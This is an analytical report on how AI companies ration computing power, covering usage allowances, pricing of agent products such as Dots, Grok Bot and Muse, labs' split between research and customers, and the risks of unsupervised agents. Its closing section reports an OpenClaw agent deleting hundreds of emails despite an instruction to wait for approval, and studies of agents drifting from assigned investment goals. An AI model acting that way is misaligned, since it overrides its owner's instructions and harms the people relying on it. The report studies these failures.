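A merged allowance helps people who use one product heavily and hurts those who use both. Suppose a company replaces a subscriber's separate allowances of 100 units for chat and 100 for coding with a pool of 150. Someone who wants 140 units of coding and 5 of chat no longer runs out, but someone who uses 90 of each is now 30 units short. If few people use up both allowances, the company can offer a smaller total and still truthfully say that most users will not notice. OpenAI did not disclose the size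 of the pool, so subscribers could not check which group they were in. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* quotes a Reddit user who planned to cancel a $20 ChatGPT plan they had kept alongside a $200 Claude plan. Subscribing to two companies' services is a common-sense response to allowances, since the user can switch to the other when one runs out.

**Grok Bot.** The cut to Grok Bot's allowance shows how little users can learn from a usage meter. On 1 November 2026, after a subscriber complained of reaching the weekly limit four days early, Elon Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He gave no figures for either. Grok's official account said xAI had adjusted allocations because of the cost. According to IBTimes Australia, the account also described a separate fault, since fixed, that had made the usage dashboard read too high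 for many users but had not affected metering.

Users' reports are consistent with a cut of about half. One said the meter jumped from 44% to 87% in 24 minutes. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* describes jumps from 50% to 100%, 35% to 78% and 70% to 100%, supposedly with no agents running and in some cases while the owner slept. If a company halves an allowance midweek, the share already used immediately doubles, up to 100%, even without new work. However, the dashboard fault could have produced similar readings, and some users may have had forgotten background tasks running. Nobody outside xAI can tell these explanations apart without knowing the old and new allowances.

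xAI had widened access quickly before the cut. Grok Bot launched in August on plans that cost from $120 per seat to $300 a month, according to Digital Trends' *Grok Bot wants to take work off your plate*. By November it was available from $30. It had 800,000 paid weekly users at the start of October, twice as many as in September, UA.News' *Musk says Grok Bot costs are too high* reports.

SpaceX also leases data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. These leases produced much of the growth in its AI division's revenue, which was $7.56 billion in the third quarter. At $30 a month each, 800,000 Grok Bot users would bring in $72 million a quarter, about 1% of the division's revenue. Many users pay more than $30, but SpaceX can't rent out the racks that serve them. Musk said he wanted to split computing power evenly between the company's own products and outside customers, although demand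 for Grok Bot might change the ratio.

### Peak-hour limits

A weekly allowance does little to stop customers from all working at the same time. Providers can't save the computing power that goes unused at night for the next morning, so they need enough chips for the busiest hour or have to turn work away.

Suppose customers need 100 racks during eight working hours and 40 during the other sixteen. The company needs 100 racks, but on average only 60 are busy. If customers moved a fifth of the daytime work to the other hours, they would need 80 racks during working hours and 50 the rest of the time, so the company could do the same total work with 80 racks.

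Anthropic limited usage at peak hours in spring 2026, when its capacity fell short of demand and paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the risk of losing customers to OpenAI because he considered buying too much capacity more dangerous. Labs often have to pay for computing power before they know how many customers they will have, and he warned that overbuying could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

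Peak-hour limits most hurt people who need answers during the working day, such as a programmer fixing a fault while customers wait. Agents' work should be easier to shift to off-peak hours. If nobody needs a report until morning, the agent can write it at midnight without inconveniencing its owner, provided the software can schedule the run and the agent won't need anyone's approval overnight.

Outages also ration computing power, but by chance. A user with a trivial question may get through while an agent nine hours into a job loses its connection. A limit announced in advance does less harm to long runs than an outage, because the user can plan around it.

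### Token-based billing

Under token-based billing, customers pay for the tokens their agents use and decide which runs are worth the money. GitHub has moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to usage-based credits. OpenAI's rate card for business customers also sets prices in credits. Some prices are per million tokens, with separate rates for new and cached input, and others are a fixed number of credits per message, task or minute.

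Heavy users lose their subsidy and take on a risk that the company used to bear, because the cost of a run varies widely even on the same task. A customer with one important job can't average out this variation the way a company with a million customers can, and may use a weaker model or not try the job at all.

*Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) explains why OpenAI combined allowances with credits for Codex and for Sora, its video generator. With allowances alone, people had to stop when they were getting the most value, while charging for usage from the first token discouraged them from exploring. Raising the limits for everyone would have used up OpenAI's capacity.

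In the combined system, a request draws on the user's allowance first. If the allowance runs out, the system checks that the user has credits before letting the request continue. It deducts the credits a moment later so that it can keep a full record of each charge. OpenAI refunds any overspending the delay causes.

Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy a reset, which immediately restores their five-hour and weekly allowances. A reset brings the next weekly allowance forward and replaces whatever is left of the current one, so someone who buys a reset with 30% remaining loses that 30%. OpenAI generally gives no refunds, according to its *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*.

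Businesses can set spending caps, which matter more for agents than for chat because an agent may use up its budget while nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* distinguishes these caps from usage alerts, which notify the recipient but do not stop anything. If an administrator sets only an alert and it arrives overnight, the agents may keep adding charges until morning. Even with a cap, requests already in progress can push the balance slightly below zero.

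### Routing to smaller models

A provider can also leave the allowance alone and make each task cheaper. With routing, its software sends each request to a larger or smaller model according to how hard the request appears to be. If a share $q$ of the work goes to a model that costs a seventh as much, the average cost falls to

$$1 - \tfrac{6}{7}q$$

of the original. Routing 80% of the work reduces the cost by more than two thirds, as in the last row of the table.

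The risk falls on users with hard tasks that look easy. The smaller model may fail, or produce a worse result that the user has nothing to compare with. A second attempt uses up some of the saving, and checking a weaker model's work can cost more than the model saves in tokens, as the earlier comparison of Sonnet and Fable showed.

Some users would welcome a downgraded service from a cheaper model. After Musk's comment about Grok Bot, the investor Martin Casado asked him whether this was possible, since much of his own use was basic. If users choose the smaller model themselves, as Codex lets them, they know which model did the work. But an always-on agent makes too many small decisions for its owner to choose a model each time.

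### Restricting or closing a product

If a product costs too much to offer everyone, a company can limit it to expensive plans. The high price reduces the number of users, and their fees cover more computing power. Everyone else loses access, including people who would have used very little. OpenAI did this with Dots, and xAI did it when it launched Grok Bot.

A company can also stop taking new customers, as OpenAI did with its $200 plan. Existing subscribers keep their service, but people who arrive later can't sign up, however much they are willing to pay.

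OpenAI went further with Sora and closed it. As recently as February 2026, Cohen had described use of both Sora and Codex as growing faster than expected, and OpenAI was selling credits for both. Unlike an allowance, closing a product frees all the chips that served it, but it also ends access for customers who would have paid the full cost. A company has good reason to close a product that covers its own costs if it can earn more by using the chips elsewhere. Users can only move to a competitor, and they may be slower to build their work around the company's next product.

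### How Dots reached the $20 plan

Several of these methods were applied to Dots within nine weeks. At launch, only Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and some business customers could use Dots. All Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest public model.

Each Dot's cloud computer is the smaller expense. One user found that his Dot's machine had about 9.7 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chip, according to *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* on the product blog Gadget Flow. The model runs elsewhere, so the machine needs little more than that to handle a browser and some files. Still, at the 8 cents an hour Anthropic charges to run an agent on its servers, a machine that never stopped would cost $58 a month. A company selling an always-on agent for $20 a month has to pause the machine when the agent is idle or run it for much less.

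The model was the larger expense. On 3 November OpenAI said it would route some Dots tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model, according to Nusca's newsletter for Fortune. About two weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said needed fewer output tokens for demanding work. On 19 November it began testing Dots with a small number of Plus subscribers and opened them to everyone on its standard business plan, as Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports. It opened Dots to all Plus subscribers on 2 December.

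OpenAI attributes the wider release to a breakthrough in efficiency. A month earlier, OpenAI's Adam Fry had said that bringing Dots to the masses would require one. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), the company says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test, LifeVal, which includes jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

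A sevenfold saving is about the right size. Going from a $100 plan to a $20 plan cuts revenue per subscriber to a fifth, so the cost of serving each one has to fall to a fifth as well if the ratio of cost to revenue is to stay the same. If Plus subscribers gave their Dots the same work as Pro subscribers, the formula shows that OpenAI would have to route 93% of it to Sol:

$$1 - \tfrac{6}{7}q = \tfrac{1}{5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.93$$

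The actual requirement is probably lower, because GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and people on a $20 plan are likely to ask for less. But efficiency alone would barely cover the difference, and OpenAI kept other controls.

At public prices, $20 pays for nine of the 100-step runs described earlier if they use GPT-6.2 Sol, or two if they use GPT-6.2 Astra. If half of the price is profit margin, as Epoch AI guessed for an earlier OpenAI model, $20 would cover the cost of providing twice as many. An agent that only wakes every half hour to check for news would use about $4 of the $20. A $20 plan can therefore support a Dot that sorts email and watches for a price to drop, but not one that does long jobs every day.

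OpenAI's rules match this arithmetic. Dots have daily caps that differ between Plus and Pro, but Samir Ahmed, who leads work on Dots, did not tell Engadget what they are. Dots have their own allowance, so reading email in the background does not use up the one for Work and Codex. Jobs that a Dot starts in Work or Codex take more computing power and do count against that second allowance, which OpenAI did not raise for Plus subscribers when it gave them Dots in December.

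Some of the terms are also temporary. OpenAI has raised the daily allowance for Dots for now but says this could change, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*. Enterprise customers can use Dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year, so the company seems willing to lose money to gain users. The release is good evidence that Dots have become cheaper to run, but not that $20 covers the cost of running them.

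### How Meta can offer Muse for free

Muse also runs on a cloud computer and keeps working after its user leaves the app, so Meta faces similar costs. Yet Muse has a free tier, open to anyone in the United States or Canada. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites an estimate of more than 10 million downloads in just over a month.

The free tier probably has limits too. Gadget Flow describes public threads where many people share referral codes for extra tokens, which would be pointless if free use were unlimited. Many downloads also lead to little use. Muse had about 600,000 daily users in the United States a few weeks after launch, according to an estimate in Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026).

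Meta also benefits from its free users. It trains its models on what they put into the app unless they turn the setting off, and it already makes money from non-paying users by selling advertising. In its first results since the launch, Meta named shopping as one of the leading uses of Muse, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Cuts Users Off Grok Bot Amid Worry Over Cost* relays a suggestion that this could support advertising later.

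Commissions on purchases could cover the cost of serving free users. If a free user cost Meta $5 a month, 10 million of them would cost $600 million a year. If Meta earned 5% on purchases made through Muse, each user would have to spend $100 a month through it to cover the $5. Both rates are hypothetical, and Meta has not described such a plan. Such a plan would also create a conflict of interest, because an agent that chooses what to buy for its user would earn more for Meta by favouring some sellers.

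For now, the free tier is better understood as an investment. The same report describes Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company as losing vast sums on AI overall. A company with a profitable advertising business can sustain such losses for longer than one that depends on subscriptions and investors, so Meta's ability to give Muse away is weak evidence of what Muse costs to run.

### Whether metering is fair

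Metering stops light users from subsidizing heavy ones. In the example at the start, each light user pays $20 for $5 worth of computing power, and the other $15 goes towards someone else's agents. Metering also gives heavy users a reason to drop runs they don't need, which leaves more capacity for everyone.

Metering is fair only if customers know what is measured and how much they have bought. OpenAI gives estimates for some models but no fixed amounts. It reasonably argues that tasks differ so much that a promise of 50 tasks a week could be far too generous or nearly worthless. It does show users how much of their allowance remains and when it resets.

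However, a percentage doesn't show whether the total has changed. In November OpenAI discovered that it had been undercounting most users' use of its GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the week before, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, so the same allowance covered 29% less work with Astra and 20% less with Sol. OpenAI announced the error, did not charge for the past difference and gave subscribers a one-off reset. Some Reddit users suspected a deliberate cut but couldn't check. OpenAI says its support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected.

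Companies could publish allowances in a unit that doesn't depend on the task. OpenAI already sells extra usage in credits at published rates, and it valued its one-off offer to $200 subscribers at $2,500. If companies stated the weekly allowance in credits or dollars, customers would know what they had bought and could see any cut. But rivals could also undercut the plans easily, and companies would have less freedom to adjust allowances when capacity runs short, which may be why they avoid it.

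Agents working in the background can use up a customer's allowance without the customer noticing. People who chat too much know they are doing it, but an agent can get stuck at 2 a.m. and retry until the allowance is gone, leaving its owner with nothing for the working day. The owner also pays for the failed attempts. Users choose to leave the agent on, but usually without knowing what a night of use would cost.

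A separate allowance for background work, like the one for Dots, limits this damage. A setting that reserves part of the allowance for work users start themselves would also limit it. If a product has neither, the safest way to measure an agent's overnight use is to note the meter reading in the evening, leave the agent one small job, and check the meter again in the morning.

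## Dividing a lab's computing power between customers and its own research

A lab has to decide how much computing power to keep for itself before it can ration the rest among its customers. It can use the same chips to serve subscribers, train its next model, test research ideas or run agents for its own staff. Most of what outsiders know about this decision comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, and from figures that OpenAI has chosen to publish.

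### Which uses can wait

| Use | Can it wait for off-peak hours? |
|---|---|
| Customers waiting for a reply | No |
| Customers' background agents | Often, if nobody needs the result before morning |
| Training runs | Partly. A run can save its state and pause, but every pause delays the model |
| Experiments, such as small training runs that test an idea | Mostly, although a researcher may be waiting for the result |
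| Internal agents | Overnight jobs can, but an agent working alongside a researcher can't |
| Safety work | Research can. Watching live agents can't, and tests of a new model have to finish before its release |

Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted by Axios. This is easiest with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Epoch AI describes this stage as inference-heavy, so chips set up to serve customers by day should suit it at night.

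A lab can run a lot of research on the computing power its customers don't use in off-peak hours. In the earlier example, the company needs 100 racks during eight working hours and 40 the rest of the time, which leaves 960 of its 2,400 rack-hours a day unused. It could give that 40% to research without turning away any customers. The two uses conflict only when research needs more than that, or needs it during working hours.

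### How the split has changed

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and $2 billion to inference for customers. Most of the research money paid for experiments, and much less went to final training runs. By 2025 the split between research and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

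Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, most of it on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out the split from the prospectus. At most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for those uses.

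| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The last two rows, based on accounts Epoch AI compiled, are for Chinese labs with little revenue. They show that a high research share can simply mean that a lab has few customers. Anthropic's case is different because its revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years. Its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, while spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold.

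This is partly because serving each customer became cheaper. But Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had, so Tom's Hardware suspects that the shortage also held down serving costs. For customers, the shortage meant the usage limits described in the previous section.

The percentages are approximate. Epoch AI used second-hand reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Business Standard, 2026) gives the actual total as $7.33 billion, about $0.5 billion more than the two estimates combined. The research share was between 56% and 63%, depending on how much of that difference was research spending. Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chip time, because Anthropic pays very different prices for similar chips.

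Those prices mattered a great deal in the third quarter, when Anthropic's computing bill rose to $9.9 billion. About $5.0 billion of it paid for computing power under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue per dollar spent on computing power rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third.

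The short-term rental price is also the best guide to what Anthropic's research costs. The company manages its chips as one pool, so when an experiment takes a chip that was serving customers, Anthropic may have to rent a replacement at short notice. The experiment then costs the short-term price, even if it runs on a chip from a cheap ten-year contract.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

Internal agents are the fastest-growing use of computing power inside the labs. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year per researcher.

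To get these figures, OpenAI ranked its researchers by agent use and valued their tokens at the prices it charges outside developers. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures cover most, but not all, of their agent use.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It calculated agent-workdays by adding up the time all the agents ran and dividing it into eight-hour days. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each in a workday would match the average. As recently as May, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

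The 3.1 figure measures only how long agents run, as The Rundown AI points out. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task adds one agent-workday, while one that does a day's work in ten minutes adds almost nothing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead took the figure to mean more than three days of research output for each human day.

A few people account for much of the use. OpenAI found that by June, the top 1% of daily users across the whole company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. The median is therefore a poor guide to the total bill. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, so the average is at least $940 and could be several thousand.

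OpenAI's list price for tokens is higher than its cost to produce them because the price includes a profit margin. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI guessed 50% for an earlier OpenAI model. If OpenAI's costs are in that range, tokens priced at $600 cost it between $90 and $300 to produce.

However, list price may be a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up when its researcher runs agents. If OpenAI had no spare chips and a developer would have paid $600 for the same tokens, the agents cost it $600 in lost sales. When chips would otherwise be idle, such as at three in the morning, those tokens cost little more than the electricity.

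Epoch AI's estimate that this spending doubles every month applies only to the most recent data, because the method allows the growth rate to change partway through the data.

A rough calculation shows why the rate can't last. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who average $2,000 a day. (Both numbers are invented.) That is $500 million a year, or 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026. If that spending doubled every month, it would reach $50 billion in less than seven months. Halving the cost per token or doubling the budget would each postpone that by one month.

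Agents' running time has already grown more slowly than that. It less than doubled in about two months, from 3.1 workdays in mid-August to 5.7 by October.

### The value of one more chip-hour

A lab gets the most from its chips when the last hour of computing time it sells to customers is worth as much as the last hour it uses for its own research. If one is worth more, the lab should shift chips toward that use.

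The value of a sale is easy to see. The value of research is harder to estimate because it depends on how much sooner the next model arrives. If $h$ chip-hours bring the release forward by $d$ days, each day is worth $V$ in profit, and customers would pay $r$ per chip-hour after costs, the lab should keep the chips when

$$d \times V > h \times r$$

Suppose a lab can sell customers the use of 5,000 chips for 100 days at $5 per chip-hour after costs. That is 12 million chip-hours, worth $60 million. If the next model will add $20 million a day to profit, the lab should use the chips for research only if they bring the release forward by more than three days.

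Anthropic probably expects each dollar it spends on computing for research and internal use to return several more. Its accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research computing, or $593 million, to customers would have added about $4 billion, a quarter of its revenue. The real gain would have been smaller, since unmet demand is concentrated at peak hours and some of it comes from subscribers who pay a flat fee. Still, Anthropic chose to put two thirds of its computing power into research and internal use while customers were waiting.

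Research can also free up chips for customers. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, while Anthropic kept its profit margins. Anthropic's own cost per task must have fallen by about as much, so the same chips could do about two thirds more tasks.

The return on research is uncertain because models go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably didn't earn enough gross profit in GPT-5's four months as its leading model to cover its research costs in the four months before launch. The research may still have been worth funding, because some of it went into later models and a strong release helps a lab attract customers and investors.

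### When a lab would keep more for itself

A lab has more reason to use its chips for research when a rival's model is about to overtake its own. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. The blogger thezvi attributes much of the slowdown in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, although seasonal demand may have contributed. If that is right, a few months with a weaker model cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales.

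The case for keeping chips for research is even stronger if AI speeds up AI research. A better model then helps build the next one, so a chip-hour used for research today also makes later chip-hours more productive. thezvi reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. On 10 November it said it had met the definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

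A lab's cash reserves also affect how much computing power it can shift from customers to research. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It can afford to give up some sales now for a better model next year, but a lab that depends on its next funding round may not be able to.

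### Supply contracts

A lab gets most of its computing power from other companies. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The table lists the largest contracts, with terms from Tom's Hardware and Rijo's updated figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
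| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five years from the start of each lease | No, except on default |
| Google | about $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |

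Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, but its customers have made no similar commitment to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's profit margins.

Fixed contracts also affect the split. Once Anthropic has committed to paying for a chip, using it for research costs almost nothing extra unless a customer wants it. If customer demand fell, Anthropic would have spare chips and a strong reason to give them to its researchers, so research's share of computing power could rise because the business was doing badly.

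Several of Anthropic's suppliers of computing power are also its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, resell Claude and offer competing AI products, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic warned in its list of risks that these companies might put their own computing needs first and might learn about its business from what it buys, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

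The SpaceX contract carries the most risk. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, it costs about $3.1 billion a month. Three months at that rate costs almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing power in the third quarter. SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and Musk has not ruled out giving Grok Bot a larger share. So Anthropic's supply depends partly on how a competing lab divides its own chips.

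Anthropic has two ways to reduce this dependence. Its software can move work among chips from four makers, so losing one supplier would not stop all its work. It has also begun leasing data centres that partners build and run for it, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Neither helps much in the short run, and Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing power in the near future, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

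### Effects on customers, competitors and outside scrutiny

When a lab keeps more computing power for its own research, its customers get less. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit can't tell whether other customers or the lab's researchers are using the chips. Better or cheaper models may later make up for some of the lost capacity, as with Opus 5.5, but they would come too late for a business with a deadline this week.

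A start-up that wants to give a researcher $600 of OpenAI's tokens a day has to pay $600, while OpenAI pays only what the tokens cost to produce. The Rundown AI adds that the large labs' researchers get strong models early and have time to learn how to work with them. If agents make research much faster, both advantages will widen the gap between the few labs with large computing budgets and everyone else.

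When a lab keeps more of its computing power for internal use, a larger share of its agents' activity is hidden from outside scrutiny. Thousands of customers notice when a released model behaves strangely, and researchers can test it, but only the lab's staff and any evaluators it admits can observe an unreleased model that runs internal experiments.

The published accounts put training, experiments and internal agents under the single heading of research and development, with no separate line for safety work. Anthropic spent about $6 billion under this heading in six months, but an outsider can't tell whether 1% or 20% of it went to safety. OpenAI believes that the law should require labs to publicly track their progress towards automated AI research. Until it does, OpenAI publishes its figures voluntarily and can change its definitions or stop publishing.

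### Limits on what labs gain from keeping chips

Revenue pays for most of the chips. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If Anthropic sharply cut its customers' share of computing power, it could cover the lost revenue from its cash for a year or two, but the commitments continue into the 2030s. Anthropic would still need customers if it borrowed, because investors lend against its promise to make payments for years. Epoch AI found that investors are willing to finance its hardware on these terms, with Broadcom and Google taking on some of the risk.

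More agents also speed up only the part of research that agents can do. If that part takes up a share $a$ of a project's time and agents do it $s$ times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If half of a research project's time goes to writing code and agents write it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other work would take just as long. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says computing power may also become a more important limit.

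Agents and experiments compete for the same research budget. If a lab moves $20 million of a $100 million experiment budget to agents, it has to learn 25% more from each remaining dollar of experiments to break even. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments took up most of the budget, so many more agents with ideas would have helped little without more chips to test those ideas. Labs can also be held back by things other than chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

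The available measures don't show how much faster research has become. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it rose along with agent use. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but the company could have reached that figure without its models improving any faster.

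OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in agent use. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and people still choose which results to pursue. A stronger test of whether agents speed up research would give two teams the same number of chips, let only one use agents, and compare how much each improves a model.

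## Judging what can go wrong when an agent runs unsupervised

A long-running agent takes so many actions that a mistake too rare to show up in a week of testing can be likely over a month of use. If each action has a chance $p$ of causing harm and the agent takes $n$ actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100,000 actions is harmful and an agent takes 2,000 actions a day. In 30 days it takes 60,000 actions, which gives about a 45% chance of at least one harmful action. If 10,000 such agents are running, they will produce about 6,000 harmful actions in the month, spread over roughly 4,500 agents. To reduce one agent's monthly risk to 1%, the rate would have to fall to one harmful action in 6 million.

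Tests rarely run long enough to find such a fault. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 actions without harm, or 150 days of one agent's work. AI Engineer (2026) shows a slide from a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, that lists about 2,000 turns for the company's own test, Vending-Bench 2, and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on it. Petersson told the audience that he had made the chart with Claude and had not surveyed every benchmark. If each turn is one action, a 2,000-turn run has about a 2% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions, and a 175-turn run has about a 0.2% chance.

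The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one harmful action doesn't change the chance of another, but real errors are often correlated. If a single misunderstanding leads an agent to delete 100 files, the same average rate means that only about 60 of the 10,000 agents cause any harm, but each of them deletes 100 files. Agents that share a model can also fail together. They might cause no harm for nine months, then take 60,000 harmful actions in the tenth because a popular website changed. That still averages 6,000 a month, but the average isn't useful for planning.

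Self-correction reduces the risk. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm, its monthly risk falls from 45% to 6%, and the total for all the agents falls to 600. This helps only with mistakes that the agent can undo, which excludes an email it has already sent.

### Losing an instruction

An agent can lose an instruction through compaction. The instruction can also stay in the context but have less effect as more text accumulates.

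The best-known consumer case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. In a post of 23 February 2026, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

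Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*. The database describes only an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds were lost. Her explanation is plausible, because a small test inbox might never have filled the context enough to trigger compaction. If so, weeks of good behaviour had not tested the part of the system that failed. Outsiders can't confirm her explanation without the agent's log.

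*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a related weakness in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that behaved well for longer.

In a log, a lost instruction typically shows up as a sudden change in behavior just after a compaction, such as an agent that used to ask for approval and no longer does. The owner can also search each summary for the original restrictions. Not relying on the model's memory at all is safer still. If Yue's agent had not had permission to delete, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction.

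### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also depart from its goal while the instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. They then gave the agent news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no order to switch.

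The drift score was the share of money an agent invested in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one reduced drift significantly in every case.

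In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. That kind of drift is easy to miss, because a log doesn't record the actions an agent failed to take.

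Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, drift mostly fell, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

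Those models are long out of date. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored the portfolio as it stood at each moment:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A - M}{T}$$

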